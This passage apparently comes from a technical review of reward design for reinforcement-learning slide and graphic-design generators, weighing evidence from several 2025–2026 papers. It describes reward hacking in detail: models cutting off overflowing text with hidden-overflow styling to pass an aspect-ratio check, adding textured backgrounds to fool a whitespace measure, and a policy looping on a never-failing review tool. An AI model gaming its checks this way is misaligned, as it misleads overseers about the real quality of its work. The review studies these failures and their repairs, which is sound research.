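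Because the progress bonuses are clipped at zero, the program can gain reward by repeating a loop like the one in the bicycle problem. Suppose the program moves a box away from its target, which lowers the box's score by d, and then moves it straight back. The slide's score is an average over four boxes, so it falls by d/4 and then recovers. On the way back, the program receives 0.4d for the box's progress and 0.1 × d/4 = 0.025d for the slide's, or 0.425d in total. If the box is out of place for only one step, the lower alignment score reduces the reward by 0.25d. The net gain is 0.175d, and the program can repeat the loop for the rest of the attempt. Potential-based bonuses would have prevented this gain.

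But the policy edits the four boxes in a fixed rotation, so a box that moves away stays out of place for four steps, for a total penalty of d. Each loop then loses 0.575d. Even two steps out of place would make the loop a net loss of reward. The clipped bonuses are therefore harmless under a fixed rotation, but the policy could exploit them if it could choose which box to edit, as one passage of the methods section implies it can.

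The over-alignment penalty would probably discourage such loops near the target, but nobody can calculate by how much without knowing its size. It could also favor slightly misplaced boxes over perfectly placed ones. The program can choose an edit of zero when a well-placed box has its turn, and Le and Song do not state whether this counts as an edit. If it does, a perfectly placed box incurs the penalty once every four steps. A box at 0.85 avoids the penalty and loses only 0.15 points of alignment over the same four steps, so it would score better if the penalty were above 0.15.

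A more serious conflict arises if the user likes text on top of pictures. Placing a caption exactly where the user wants it adds at most 0.25 to the slide's score, because the caption is one of four boxes. If the caption lies wholly on a picture, the overlap subtracts 0.6. The program scores higher by leaving the caption in an empty area, where it adds nothing, and this is true whenever the picture would cover more than about 42% of the caption. Better training would make the program avoid the user's preferred placement more reliably. Le and Song do not state whether their random layouts contain overlaps this large.

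### Why the growth may not be reward hacking

Despite these faults, the formula still gives a low reward to a slide full of enormous boxes. If all four boxes cover the slide, each of the six pairs overlaps completely and the penalty is 3.6 per step. The alignment score is zero unless the targets are also very large, and there is no progress bonus. Leaving aside the over-alignment penalty, this is the lowest reward the formula can give.

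The user's own layout scores 1 per step if its boxes don't overlap, while four boxes the size of the slide score −3.6. The over-alignment penalty would have to exceed 4.6 per edit to make the oversized boxes the better choice. Even a layout in which all four targets coincided would score −2.6, a point more than the oversized boxes. An earlier version of the reward may have measured overlap differently, but any ordinary measure is highest when boxes coincide.

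Le and Song write that the policy always found an unintended shortcut. A shortcut is reward hacking only if it raises the reward, and they publish no training curves that would show whether this happened. *SOLE-R1* (2026), which uses a video model's estimates of progress as the reward for robots, distinguishes reward hacking from "signal-limited" failures. In a signal-limited failure, the reward correctly indicates that the robot has failed but is too flat or noisy for the robot to learn anything better. Under the formula as printed, the oversized boxes would be a signal-limited failure.

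Andrew Ng, who also worked on the shaping theorem, teaches a simple test for such cases. In *Advice for applying Machine Learning*, a program trained to minimise the squared distance from a desired position flies a helicopter badly in simulation. The designer computes the same cost for a flight by a human pilot who flies better. If the pilot's cost is lower, the formula ranks the two flights correctly and the learning algorithm has failed to find the better one. If the pilot's cost is equal or higher, the formula is wrong. Ng adds in *Machine Learning Yearning* (2018) that any performance better than the program's will do for the comparison.

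Here, the layout the user wants can take the pilot's place in the test. It scores far higher than the oversized boxes, so if training used the printed formula, the test indicates that the training was at fault.

Bad behaviour alone doesn't show whether the reward is wrong or the agent failed to learn the best policy under it. Jueng (2026), in *Q-Learning Lab*, gives an example small enough to solve exactly. An agent on a five-by-five grid can reach a goal worth 10 points in eight moves or fall into a pit in four, and each ordinary step loses 0.1 points. When Jueng changed the pit's reward from −10 to +5, the agent ended in the pit in all ten training runs. Jueng admits to having first misread this as reward hacking. The goal was still the better choice, with a discounted return of 6.38 against about 4.0 for the pit, but the agent kept ending its attempts in the pit before it could discover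 the goal. The agent behaved the same way when the pit was worth 20 points, although the pit was then the best choice under the reward. The best policy switches from the goal to the pit at a pit reward of about 7.8.

### The same task on a grid

After these failures, Le and Song moved to a grid of 9 by 16 squares, where each edit shifts or resizes a box by one square. They also split the task between two parts of the system. One estimates the user's layout from the examples, and the other moves the boxes into that layout.

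The experiment compared three ways of moving the boxes. An imitation baseline copied 2,500 demonstrations by a scripted editor that knew the user's true layout. Tabular Q-learning kept a table of estimated values for each action in each situation and updated it from experience. The third method was proximal policy optimization (PPO). With undamaged examples, the average intersection over union between the finished boxes and the user's layout was 0.741 for the imitation baseline, 0.714 for Q-learning and 0.018 for PPO.

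In the methods section, both learning algorithms get a reward based on distance to the true layout. Q-learning loses a point for each square between a box and its proper position, and then a point for each square of error in its size. PPO's penalty is the sum of the squared errors in position and size over all four boxes. The results section describes PPO's reward differently, as a distance to the estimated layout, and suggests that this reward was too noisy to learn from.

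This discrepancy matters less than it might seem, because the estimated and true layouts were close together throughout training. PPO's estimated layout was the average of the examples, which had an IoU of 0.91 with the true layout when the examples were undamaged. Le and Song planned to introduce damaged examples once PPO's error had fallen far enough, but it never did, so all the examples in training were undamaged. A policy that put each box where the estimate placed it would have scored about 0.91.

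Ng's test also applies to the grid, with Q-learning in the pilot's place. Q-learning's finished boxes were on average 0.516 squares from the true layout, counting errors in position and size together, and PPO's were 5.532 squares away. PPO's reward uses squared distances, and an average distance doesn't determine an average square, but the gap is large enough to show which mean squared error is lower. PPO's must be at least 5.532², or 30.6. No box on this grid can be more than about 24 squares from its target in this measure, so Q-learning's can be at most 24 × 0.516, or 12.4. Q-learning's finished slides therefore score higher than PPO's on the reward that PPO was supposed to maximise.

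PPO's final distance from the true layout was 5.532 with undamaged examples and exactly the same at every level of damage, even though damage changes the estimated targets that the policy receives. The boxes apparently ended in the same places whatever the targets were. Boxes that never moved, a policy that repeated one fixed sequence of edits, or a bug could each explain this.

### Other explanations for PPO's failure

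*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists faults in the reward, action set, optimisation and exploration as separate causes of failed training. For the grid editor, several of the causes other than the reward are at least as plausible as Le and Song's explanation.

PPO started from scratch. Le and Song themselves suggest training it first on demonstrations, which they already had. Network size is unlikely to have been the problem, because the imitation baseline also used 128-unit layers and learned to place boxes well. Starting PPO from the imitation baseline would also have tested the reward formula, which would be at fault if performance then fell while the reward rose.

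PPO's task was also harder than Q-learning's. At each step, PPO chose one of eight edits for each of the four boxes, which makes 4,096 combinations. Both methods adjusted position before size, but Q-learning handled one box at a time and chose among only four edits, either the four that move a box or the four that resize it. If offsets are whole numbers of squares, its table for positions has only 31 × 17 × 4 = 2,108 entries, and Q-learning has to learn only to reduce the offset.

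Because four simultaneous edits share one reward, good and bad moves are easy to confuse. Suppose one box goes from two squares away to one, cutting its squared error by 3, while another goes from ten squares away to eleven, adding 21 to its squared error. The total reward falls by 18, and PPO makes both moves less likely, including the good one, unless its critic had predicted an even worse result. These errors average out slowly over many attempts. They are the only obvious source of the noise that Le and Song suspect, since the distance itself is exact. A separate reward for each box would remove most of that noise.

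The size of the rewards may also have caused trouble. If the average distance of 5.532 is per box, the four squared errors in a typical final PPO layout total at least 122 points at every step. Over 500 steps with γ = 0.99, that gives a return of about −12,000. The policy and the critic shared a network, and correcting critic errors in the thousands can dominate the updates to the shared layers. PPO implementations commonly guard against this by rescaling. *Hidden States as Value Gradients* (2026), for example, standardises rewards and advantages in an ordinary PPO set-up. Le and Song mention neither step. Dividing every reward by a hundred would not change the best policy, so a failure of this kind would not mean that the reward favoured the wrong slide.

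Q-learning's success doesn't completely rule out a problem with the reward. Booth and colleagues took 107 reward functions that their participants had written, all correct in the easier arrangements of the game, and trained four algorithms on each. For each algorithm, they ranked the rewards by how well it performed with them. The rankings for PPO and Q-learning had a correlation of 0.13, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, and the result was too uncertain to rule out zero. A reward can thus suit one algorithm and fail with another. But a designer faced with such a mismatch can change the algorithm as well as the reward.

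*What Broke & Why* (2026), a book of practical lessons from training language models, takes nearly the opposite view to the one Ng's test suggests. It traces most failed training to six causes, which include the data, the reward and the software but not the learning algorithm, and it calls the reward the most under-suspected of the six. Its sign of a bad reward is again that the reward rises while performance falls, and Le and Song's paper shows no such rise. Another cause is a fault in the connection between two pieces of software, which produces no error message but keeps the reward from changing. PPO's unchanging results look more like this kind of fault.

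On the published evidence, Le and Song's claim that the reward was the primary bottleneck is weak for the grid version, where the squared distance ranks good slides above bad ones and gives feedback after every edit. The reward may still have been at fault in a narrower sense, since its scale and the summing over boxes may well have made it hard for PPO to use. Their claim is more plausible for the first version, where the alignment score gives no guidance at a distance, though the plain distance failed there too. They propose learned reward models as a remedy, but on the grid such a model would have to use data to estimate a distance that the existing reward already computes exactly.

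### When the examples are wrong

Le and Song have better evidence for the other bottleneck in their title, the quality of the example slides. They damaged the examples by removing some, shifting and resizing the boxes at random, and replacing some with slides from other users. They tested each kind of damage separately and all three together. The table shows averages over 50 test slides for the combined damage.

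| Damage | Imitation, IoU | Q-learning, IoU | Q-learning, distance to estimated layout | Q-learning, distance to true layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.741 | 0.714 | 0.486 | 0.516 |
| 20% | 0.507 | 0.319 | 0.828 | 1.201 |
| 40% | 0.208 | 0.085 | 1.088 | 2.399 |
| 60% | 0.126 | 0.041 | 1.147 | 3.355 |
| 80% | 0.084 | 0.037 | 1.201 | 3.959 |

The imitation baseline already loses almost a third of its IoU at 20% damage. It learned from demonstrations without a reward, so no change to a reward formula could recover this loss.

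Q-learning declines faster as the damage increases. Its boxes stay within about a square of the estimated layout but end up farther and farther from the true one. Le and Song describe this as overfitting to the estimated targets. But Q-learning receives only each box's distance from its estimated target, so it cannot detect that the estimate is wrong.

Small errors in the estimate sharply reduce IoU when the box is small. A box four squares wide and four high that lands one square to the side of its target has an IoU of 0.6. If it is also one square too low, the IoU is 0.39.

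Slides from other users harmed the imitation baseline most. Averaged over six levels of damage from none to complete, its IoU was 0.571 with missing examples, 0.440 with shifted and resized boxes, and 0.323 with other users' slides. A simple average of the examples shows why. If two of ten slides are missing, the average of the remaining eight is nearly the same. If two come from a user who puts the caption eight squares farther to the right, the average moves 1.6 squares to the right. A caption four squares wide then has an IoU of only 0.43 with the position the first user wants.

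## Slide generators trained on layout rules

The Stanford slide editor started from random behaviour and had to learn how to place a box. The strongest evidence for hand-written rewards comes from training a language model that already makes passable slides, which is an easier starting point. In *AeSlides*, Pan, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained GLM-4.7-Flash, a model that the Chinese company Zhipu AI had already trained on a large collection of slides. The model writes each slide in HTML, the markup language of web pages, and a browser turns it into a picture. Because the model handles only text, it does not receive the picture as input, and it often writes more than fits on the page or leaves half the page empty.

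In each training example, the model receives a user's request, the research gathered for it and the slides so far, and writes the next slide. A program then renders the slide and scores it for four layout faults. The model gets only this one score for the whole slide.

Pan and colleagues chose the four faults using human annotations. Six annotators with experience in slide design checked about 2,000 slides for 21 kinds of fault. They also compared pairs of slides made for the same request, picking the better one overall. Layout faults predicted these preferences best, with a fitted weight of 4.43, compared with 2.49 for colour and style, the next strongest predictor. The four faults are a wrong aspect ratio (56.0% of slides), too much whitespace (46.5%), visual imbalance (25.0%) and colliding elements (13.9%). The most common fault was an unsuitable image (80.8%), but none of the four measurements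 can detect it.

### Four measurements of a rendered page

A slide should have an aspect ratio of 16:9, but a slide built as a web page grows with its content. The program opens the page in a browser window 1,280 pixels wide and 10 pixels high, reads the full height of the content and resizes the window to match. A slide with too much text might be 900 pixels high instead of 720, which makes its ratio 1.42 instead of 1.78.

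To find whitespace, the program converts the picture to shades of grey. For each pixel, it calculates the standard deviation of brightness in a surrounding rectangle of 201 by 151 pixels. If the result is below 2.5, on a scale from 0 (black) to 255 (white), the pixel counts as empty. The rectangle is so large that gaps between letters or lines of text don't count as empty. The program also ignores the slide's margins.

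The collision measure uses the browser's bounding box for each element. It ignores invisible elements and the small parts of drawings, then checks for three problems: boxes that overlap when neither belongs inside the other, elements that stick out of their container, and elements that run off the slide. Watermarks and corner badges don't count unless they cover the main content. The program weights the remaining problems and combines them into a score.

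For imbalance, the program finds the layout's visual centre, which is like a centre of gravity for its elements, and measures how far this lies from the middle of the slide:

d = √[((x − 0.5)/0.05)² + ((y − 0.5)/0.15)²]

Here x and y give the visual centre's position as fractions of the slide's width and height. A centre 0.10 too far to the right gives d = 0.10/0.05 = 2.0, while one 0.10 too low gives d = 0.10/0.15 = 0.67. Pan and colleagues made the sideways tolerance three times as strict because people notice sideways imbalance more. Before training, the model's slides averaged 1.545, equivalent to a purely sideways shift of about 8% of the slide's width. The formula can't distinguish accidental imbalance from a deliberate choice, such as a large photograph on the left with a single line of text beside it.

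### From measurements to rewards

The reward for the aspect ratio is highest at 16:9 and falls on both sides, but faster for slides that are too tall, which were the more common error:

R = exp(−16e² − 64 max(−e − 0.04, 0)²)

where e is the natural logarithm of the slide's ratio divided by 16/9. The second term applies only to slides more than about 4% too tall. A slide 792 pixels high, 10% over the limit, gets 0.71, and one 900 pixels high gets 0.05. For slides that are too short by the same factors, at 655 and 576 pixels, the rewards are 0.86 and 0.45.

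The other three measurements each have two thresholds. Anything better than the first earns 1, anything worse than the second earns 0, and between them the reward follows an S-shaped curve called smoothstep, 3u² − 2u³, where u runs from 0 at the bad threshold to 1 at the good one. Halfway between the thresholds the reward is 0.5, but a quarter of the way up it is only 0.16, so a given improvement is worth most in the middle of the range. The thresholds also remove any incentive to keep perfecting a slide that is already good enough. (Pan and colleagues list thresholds of 0.8 and 0.995 for whitespace, which can't apply to the whitespace scores they report, since these average less than 0.1. They probably refer to the share of the slide that has content.)

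To combine the four rewards into one training signal, ordinary GRPO would add them up for each of the eight slides written for a prompt, then calculate advantages from the totals. The reward that varies most within the group would therefore have the most influence. Suppose the aspect-ratio reward has a standard deviation of 0.30 within a group and the collision reward 0.03. If the two are uncorrelated, their sum has a standard deviation of √(0.30² + 0.03²) = 0.3015. A slide one standard deviation above average on aspect ratio gains 0.30/0.3015 = 0.995 in advantage, while a slide one standard deviation above average on collisions gains 0.03/0.3015 = 0.0995, a tenth as much.

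GDPO (group reward-decoupled normalisation policy optimisation) divides each reward by its own spread before adding them up. Suppose a slide is 0.30 above its group's average on aspect ratio and 0.06 below it on collisions. Under ordinary GRPO its advantage is 0.24/0.3015 = 0.80, so training makes such slides more likely. GDPO divides the two differences by their separate spreads, 0.30 and 0.03, which gives +1 and −2. The total is −1, so training makes such slides less likely. GDPO then rescales the totals across the whole batch of prompts, which doesn't change the relative influence of the two rewards. In simulations with four rewards and groups of eight, Pan and colleagues found that a reward with about three times the spread of the others already dominated the result.

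Normalising each reward separately can magnify small differences between slides, including measurement errors. For example, a spread of 0.03 may mean that the eight slides hardly differ in their collisions, but dividing by 0.03 makes those differences much larger. Separate normalisation also partly overrides the designer's weights, because multiplying one reward by ten before normalisation changes almost nothing.

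### Results of the training

Training used each of 5,704 prompts once, on one machine with eight graphics processors. The table compares the trained model with the untrained model, two versions trained on a model's judgement instead of rules, and two commercial models. Higher is better in the first and last columns, and lower is better in the others. Experienced slide designers gave the human ratings. For each request, they saw the systems' slides side by side, in random order and without the systems' names.

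| System | Within 5% of 16:9 | Whitespace | Collisions | Imbalance | Human rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7-Flash before training | 36% | 0.059 | 0.126 | 1.545 | 3.31 |
| Trained on GPT-5-mini's score for the HTML | 64% | 0.053 | 0.161 | 1.754 | 3.31 |
| Trained on GPT-5-mini's score for the picture | 45% | 0.049 | 0.106 | 1.472 | 3.35 |
| Trained on the four rules, ordinary GRPO | 75% | 0.032 | 0.087 | 1.071 | 3.44 |
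| Trained on the four rules, GDPO | 85% | 0.033 | 0.072 | 1.111 | 3.56 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 32% | 0.034 | 0.097 | 1.319 | 3.44 |
| GPT-5.2 | 26% | 0.039 | 0.254 | 1.322 | 3.08 |

This experiment changes only the reward and keeps the model, prompts and training method fixed, so it is much better evidence than a comparison of finished products. The human ratings also show that the higher scores were not just an effect of training on the test. The trained model's lead over the untrained model is statistically significant. Its lead over Claude Sonnet 4.5 is doubtful, because it won only 52% of the comparisons and the result was just short of the usual threshold in one of two significance tests (p = 0.067).

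Pan and colleagues also removed each rule in turn. Without the whitespace rule, the whitespace score rose to 0.093, well above the untrained model's 0.059. Without the collision rule, collisions rose from 0.126 to 0.200, and without the imbalance rule, imbalance rose from 1.545 to 2.289. Training evidently improved what the remaining rules measured by worsening what was no longer measured. Some of the 17 faults that had no rule may have worsened in the same way, but the rise in the human rating suggests that any such losses were smaller than the gains.

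### Rules against model judges

Pan and colleagues tested their measurements and three image-reading models from OpenAI against the annotators' labels. The F1 score combines the share of flagged slides that have a fault with the share of faulty slides that get flagged, and is 1 for a perfect detector.

| Fault | Rules, F1 | Best model judge, F1 | Coin flip, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aspect ratio | 0.83 | 0.54 | 0.58 |
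| Whitespace | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.51 |
| Collisions | 0.47 | 0.43 | 0.13 |
| Imbalance | 0.61 | 0.47 | 0.22 |

The models did worst on aspect ratio, which a browser can measure directly. GPT-5.2 accepted nearly every slide as 16:9, including some that were almost square.

The collision rule is weak at detecting collisions. Its F1 of 0.47 and a related score that gives more weight to missed faults imply that annotators found a collision in only about two in five of the slides it flagged, and that it missed almost half of the slides with collisions. Pan and colleagues attribute this partly to borderline cases, and point out that training depends more on ranking slides than on classifying them. If we pick one slide with a collision and one without, the rule gives the slide with the collision the worse score 79% of the time, compared with 70% for GPT-5.2. This is a reasonable defence, but training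 compares slides written for the same prompt, which may be harder to rank than slides picked at random.

The rules also produced fewer tied scores during training. GPT-5-mini, scoring from 0 to 5, gave all eight slides for a prompt the same score about 30% of the time, and the policy learns nothing from such a group. With the rules and GDPO, this happened 0.14% of the time. Some of the rules' success may therefore come from finer scores, and a judge that ranked the eight slides directly might have done better. *CogEvol* (2026), which trains a model to build teaching materials, handles the same problem by adding random noise of up to 0.03 to the advantages. This keeps the update from vanishing, but the noise carries no information about which slide is better. Its slide reward weights a content judge at 0.6 and rules at 0.4.

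Pan and colleagues conclude that current image-reading models are inadequate as judges or as a source of rewards for slides. Their evidence supports this only for the models they tested, and stronger ones have appeared since. They trained with GPT-5-mini and the smaller GPT-5-nano and left out GPT-5.2 because of its cost, although they estimate that it could rate 50,000 slides for only about $200.

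They also suspect reward hacking in the version trained on GPT-5-mini's judgment of the picture. GPT-5-mini scored that version 4.754 and the one trained on rules with ordinary GRPO 4.729, but people and GPT-5.2 preferred the GRPO version trained on rules. A difference of 0.025 points is weak evidence, and GPT-5-mini rated the final version, trained on rules with GDPO, higher than either.

### Repairing the measurement

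The model learned to exploit the rules. It set a minimum height for the page, which stretches a short slide to the right shape, and used *overflow: hidden*, which makes the browser cut off whatever doesn't fit. A slide with 900 pixels of content then measured 720, with the last lines missing. The model also improved its whitespace score by adding textured backgrounds or background pictures. A fine pattern whose pixels alternate between two greys ten levels apart has a standard deviation of 5, twice the limit for an area to count as empty.

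Pan and colleagues found that penalising these tricks explicitly made the model quickly abandon any design in which it tended to make errors, so its slides became less varied. They changed the measurement instead. The program strips out the minimum heights and the cut-off instruction before it measures the page, so hidden text spills out again and makes the slide too tall. Before measuring whitespace, it removes background images and slightly blurs the picture of the slide, which flattens fine textures but leaves headings and photographs visible.

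A repair of this kind affects only the dishonest use of a technique. For example, a designer might use *overflow: hidden* to crop a photograph to a circle, and a penalty on the instruction itself would lower the score of every slide that did so. After the repair, these slides lose no points, but cutting off text no longer improves the aspect ratio.

*GLM-5* (2026), Zhipu's technical report on a much larger model, describes nearly the same problem two months earlier. Its slide reward has three levels. The first checks properties in the markup, such as position, spacing, colour and font, and detects duplicate or invented images. The second measures the elements after a browser has rendered them, and the third checks the rendered image for abnormal patterns of whitespace. During training the model cut off overlong content and manipulated the spacing, so Zhipu closed these loopholes in the renderer.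 The share of pages in the correct 16:9 format rose from 40% to 92%. People preferred GLM-5's slides to those of its predecessor, GLM-4.5, in 67.5% of comparisons, but the two models differ in much besides this reward, so the result doesn't show how much the rules contributed.

The same approach works outside slides. In *Rendering-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Vector Graphics Generation* (2025), a model wrote code for drawings, and the size declared in that code set the resolution at which the reward function compared the drawing with its target. The model exploited this until the trainers set a fixed size themselves. When asked to draw a picture from a description, the model sometimes wrote the description into the picture, so the trainers removed all text before scoring. As a result, a poster or shop sign that needs words gets no credit for them.

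Somebody has to notice the trick before the rule can be repaired, and each repair changes what the score means. *CogEvol* therefore rescores every earlier model whenever the reward changes. Otherwise, a repaired rule could make a better model look worse than its predecessor.

### When penalties drive out useful actions

*Learning to Present* (Ananda Kumar and Arunachalam, 2026) shows how far a policy can go to avoid risky actions. The system, SlideRL, trains a seven-billion-parameter language model to make a whole presentation using 14 tools, including ones for searching the web, writing an outline, creating a slide and reviewing the deck. The reward is a weighted average of six scores, with a total weight of 10. Simple rules for structure have a weight of 1, successful rendering has 2 and content has 2. Claude Opus 4.6 rates the appearance of the slides once from the HTML and once from a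 screenshot, and these two ratings have a combined weight of 3.

The last 2 go to an unusual test in which a language model reads the finished deck and guesses the topic, audience, number of slides and main themes in the original request. A program then compares the guess with the request. The request serves as a kind of ground truth for whether the deck communicates its purpose, although a deck could score well by printing its topic and audience on the first slide.

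After each action, the system calculates the change in the total score and adds 0.01 if the action succeeded. Ananda Kumar and Arunachalam describe this as potential-based shaping, but the 0.01 is not a difference between two potentials, so the theorem's guarantee doesn't cover it. By the end of a 1,000-step training run, the model used all 35 turns to call the review tool and made no slides. The review tool always succeeds, so the model collected 35 × 0.01 = 0.35 points.

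They attribute the collapse to the bonus, the lack of a KL penalty and the use of only two attempts per prompt. But a deck with a quality score of 0.72 would have earned more than twice as much as the loop from its quality gains alone. The penalties may explain the collapse better. Training deducted 1 point for a failed tool call and 2 for an unreadable answer. After step 300, the highest reward in their training log is exactly 0, where a working bonus would have produced 0.01. The model probably favored the review tool because calls to it could not fail. If creating a slide adds 0.1 points when it works and loses 1 point when it doesn't, doing nothing is better if more than one attempt in eleven fails.

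Ananda Kumar and Arunachalam evaluated the model from step 200, before the collapse. It scored 0.724 on their reward, compared with 0.544 before training and 0.794 for Claude Opus 4.6. The share of decks it completed rose from 70.8% to 95.8%. The average rendering scores, 0.708 and 0.958, match these shares, which suggests that unfinished decks scored zero. In that case, finished decks averaged 0.77 before training and 0.76 after, and the entire improvement came from finishing more often. That is useful, but it doesn't support the use of judged scores for appearance. No humans rated the slides, and *Building Presentation Intelligence for High-Quality Slide Generation* objects that nobody checked the judge's reliability either.

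### Five rules with equal weights

*Building Presentation Intelligence for High-Quality Slide Generation*, from Peking University and Alibaba, applies rules like those of AeSlides to whole presentations, which can take the model up to 128 actions. It adds a fifth rule for font size and takes the plain average of the five scores, so nobody has to choose weights. (Tests of different weightings exist for *GDB-Reward*, the graphic-design reward.)

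Weighting the rules equally still leaves many choices to make within them. The aspect-ratio formula and its constants are the same as in AeSlides. For whitespace, a slide gets full marks if at least 70% of its central area has content and none if less than 20% does. The font rule counts text between 14 and 52 pixels as ideal and deducts 0.5, half of the full font score, if even one label other than a footnote is smaller than 12 pixels. If 90% of the text area is ideal and 10% is set at 11 pixels, the formula gives 0.9 × (1 − 2 × 0.1) = 0.72, and the deduction lowers this to 0.22.

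The collision score starts at 1 and drops by 0.5 for each error, so a slide with two errors and a slide with twenty both score zero. If all eight attempts have at least two errors, the rule rewards the tidiest no more than the others. As printed, the rule also counts any text or image within 8 pixels of the slide's edge as an error. A slide filled to its edges by a photograph would lose half a point, though designers often do this on purpose.

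The balance rule ignores titles and footers, and compares the area of content in the left and right halves of the slide and in the top and bottom halves. A 60–40 split between left and right gives 0.8, which the formula raises to the power of 1.5 to get 0.72. A 70–30 split gives 0.46. Other factors reduce the score if the content within each half lies far from the centre.

The loophole that Pan and colleagues closed could reappear here. The strictest prompt used to generate training examples requires the model to set *overflow: hidden* on every slide, so text that the browser cuts off no longer makes the page taller. The rule for the slide's edge may still catch this text, because a browser reports a line's position even if the line is invisible.

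The researchers first trained two models on examples from stronger models, then used the rules as a reward. On PresentBench, a set of presentation tasks similar to those used in training, the total of the five scores rose from 4.14 to 4.20 out of 5 for the 27-billion-parameter model and from 4.16 to 4.36 for the 35-billion-parameter one. Results were uneven on GDPVal, a benchmark of realistic professional tasks. The version of the smaller model that did best on PresentBench rose from 3.35 to 3.37, but its aspect-ratio score fell from 0.70 to 0.58. Even simple layout habits, such as using the right page shape, may not carry over from one type of task to another.

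The two research groups also disagree about the KL penalty. When Pan and colleagues removed it, the model's total reward rose from 3.35 to 3.89 out of 4, and 95% of slides had the right shape. But the slides became rather monotonous, because the model put almost everything into a few safe templates and abandoned the more varied designs it had learned from examples.

In the Peking University and Alibaba experiments, removing the penalty gave equal or better scores on PresentBench, and the researchers conclude that the penalty mainly holds the model back. Their penalty was already a hundred times weaker, with a coefficient of 0.001 instead of 0.1. More importantly, higher scores don't refute the objection, since scores also rose in AeSlides. None of the five rules measures variety, and a rater who compares two presentations at a time can't see that the model gives everyone the same design.

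### A quarter of a point

In AeSlides, excess whitespace fell by 44%, collisions fell by 43%, and the share of slides with the right shape more than doubled. The human rating rose by 0.25 points, or 7.6%.

These numbers are not on comparable scales. Collisions affected only about one slide in seven in the annotated sample, so even a large reduction leaves most slides unchanged. Aspect ratio matters more, and the annotators said it affected their judgement most. Training brought another 49% of slides within 5% of the right shape. If this explains the whole rise in the rating, each repaired slide gained about half a point, a sizeable improvement on a five-point scale.

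Comparing presentations in pairs makes similar gains look larger. In a blind test of 150 cases for each model, three people compared the Peking University and Alibaba presentations from before and after reinforcement learning. They preferred the look of the later version in 77.1% of cases for the smaller model and 82.4% for the larger one, although the smaller model's total on PresentBench had risen by at most 0.06 points. A slight but visible improvement in most presentations is enough to win most comparisons. They preferred the later version less often on overall quality, in 66.9% and 71.8% of cases, as expected, since the reward ignores content.

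The ratings show that the rules cover only part of what people value. Only 32% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's slides had the right shape, compared with 75% for the model trained on rules with ordinary GRPO, and Claude's slides did worse on the other three measures too. Yet people rated both models 3.44. Something else about Claude's slides made up for those faults, perhaps their text, colours or choice of images. The four rules are useful for finding faults in a given model's slides, but they are a poor guide to which of two models makes better slides.

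### What the starting model contributes

A reward of this kind can leave out most of what makes a slide good because the starting model already supplies it. Before any of this training, GLM-4.7-Flash could write sensible text, choose a design and produce working HTML, and people already rated its slides higher than GPT-5.2's. If a policy started from nothing, the layout rules alone would give it no extra reward for writing sensible text instead of neatly arranged nonsense. The KL penalty keeps GLM-4.7-Flash close to what it already does well.

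Another reason a single score per slide is enough is that the starting model already gets some slides right. If 36% of its slides have the right shape and the eight attempts at a prompt are independent, all eight fail only about 3% of the time, so nearly every group contains good and bad examples to compare. At the FlowFree video model's initial success rate, all eight would fail 82% of the time. The smooth curves in AeSlides also help, because they distinguish between two slides that both fail.

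In the Peking University and Alibaba results, learning from examples improved layout scores on PresentBench more than reinforcement learning did. For the smaller model, learning from examples raised the total of the five layout scores by 0.33, and the best reinforcement learning run added 0.06. For the larger model, the gains were 0.31 and 0.20. Hand-written rules also contributed to the first step, because the researchers had used them to remove examples with rendering failures, overflowing text or overlapping content from the data chosen for both models. Zhipu similarly reused GLM-5's reward functions to select the best of several generated slides as new training examples. A rule used as a filter is less vulnerable to hacking than one used as a reward, because the model that wrote the examples was not trained to satisfy it.

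## Graphic design: choosing the terms and their weights

PPO and GRPO maximise a single score, so a reward designer who measures several qualities must also decide how to combine them. The Peking University and Alibaba researchers took an unweighted average of their five rules for slides. Combining the same measurements differently can reverse the ranking of two designs.

*GDB-Reward*, from the University of Surrey and the company Lica World, explains the choice of reward terms and weights in unusual detail. It trains Qwen3.5-9B, a language model with nine billion parameters, to write prompts for an image generator. The model receives a machine-readable list of the texts, colours and pictures in an existing poster or flyer and rewrites it as a paragraph. The generator draws a new version from that paragraph, and the reward function scores the image. GRPO updates only the language model, not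 the generator, which is either FLUX.1 or the newer FLUX.2.

### Nine measurements on one scale

The measurements come in different units, so a formula converts each one to a score from 0 to 1. In the table, m is the raw measurement.

| Measurement | What it captures | Conversion | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamSim and LPIPS | How different the image looks from the original design | e^(−m/20) | 6.7% each |
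| SSIM | Structural similarity to the original, from −1 to 1 | (m + 1)/2 | 6.7% |
| ImageReward | Predicted human preference | 1/(1 + e^(−m)) | 6.7% |
| NIMA | Predicted aesthetic rating, from 1 to 10 | (m − 1)/9 | 6.7% |
| Colour distance | Gap between each specified colour and the nearest main colour in the image | e^(−m/20) | 16.7% |
| Text accuracy | How much of the text a program can read back correctly | None needed | 16.7% |
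| Two element counts | Error in the number of elements, compared with the original image and with its description | max(0, 1 − m) | 16.7% each |

The first five scores make up one third of the total, colour and text another third, and the two counts the rest. Trained networks supply most of the measurements, so the researchers' own work was choosing which measurements to use, how to convert them into scores and how to weight them.

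The conversions act as a second set of weights. A one-point rise in the predicted aesthetic rating adds 0.007 to the total, while a fall in the average colour distance from 20 to 10 adds 0.040, more than five times as much. The researchers classify the two counts as "spatial accuracy", but a poster with the right number of elements gets full marks for both even if every element is in the wrong place.

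When a measurement does not apply, for instance because a design has no text, the reward averages the remaining ones. This is safe if the request alone determines which measurements apply. If the generated image could also affect this, the policy could learn to remove its worst score from the average by making that measurement inapplicable.

### Averaging, multiplying or taking the minimum

The researchers chose an average because they thought multiplying the scores would punish a single weakness too severely, and taking the minimum would let the worst measurement control training. Four designs with three scores each show the difference.

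| Design | Scores | Average | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 | 0.63 | 0.081 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.9, 0.9, 0.2 | 0.67 | 0.162 | 0.2 |
| C | 1.0, 0.9, 0.1 | 0.67 | 0.090 | 0.1 |
| D | 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.216 | 0.6 |

The mediocre design D ranks last under the average but first under the product and the minimum. B and C are both small improvements on A. B fixes some of A's weakness, C perfects one of A's strengths, and both raise the average by the same amount. The product doubles for B but rises by only a ninth for C, and the minimum does not change for C.

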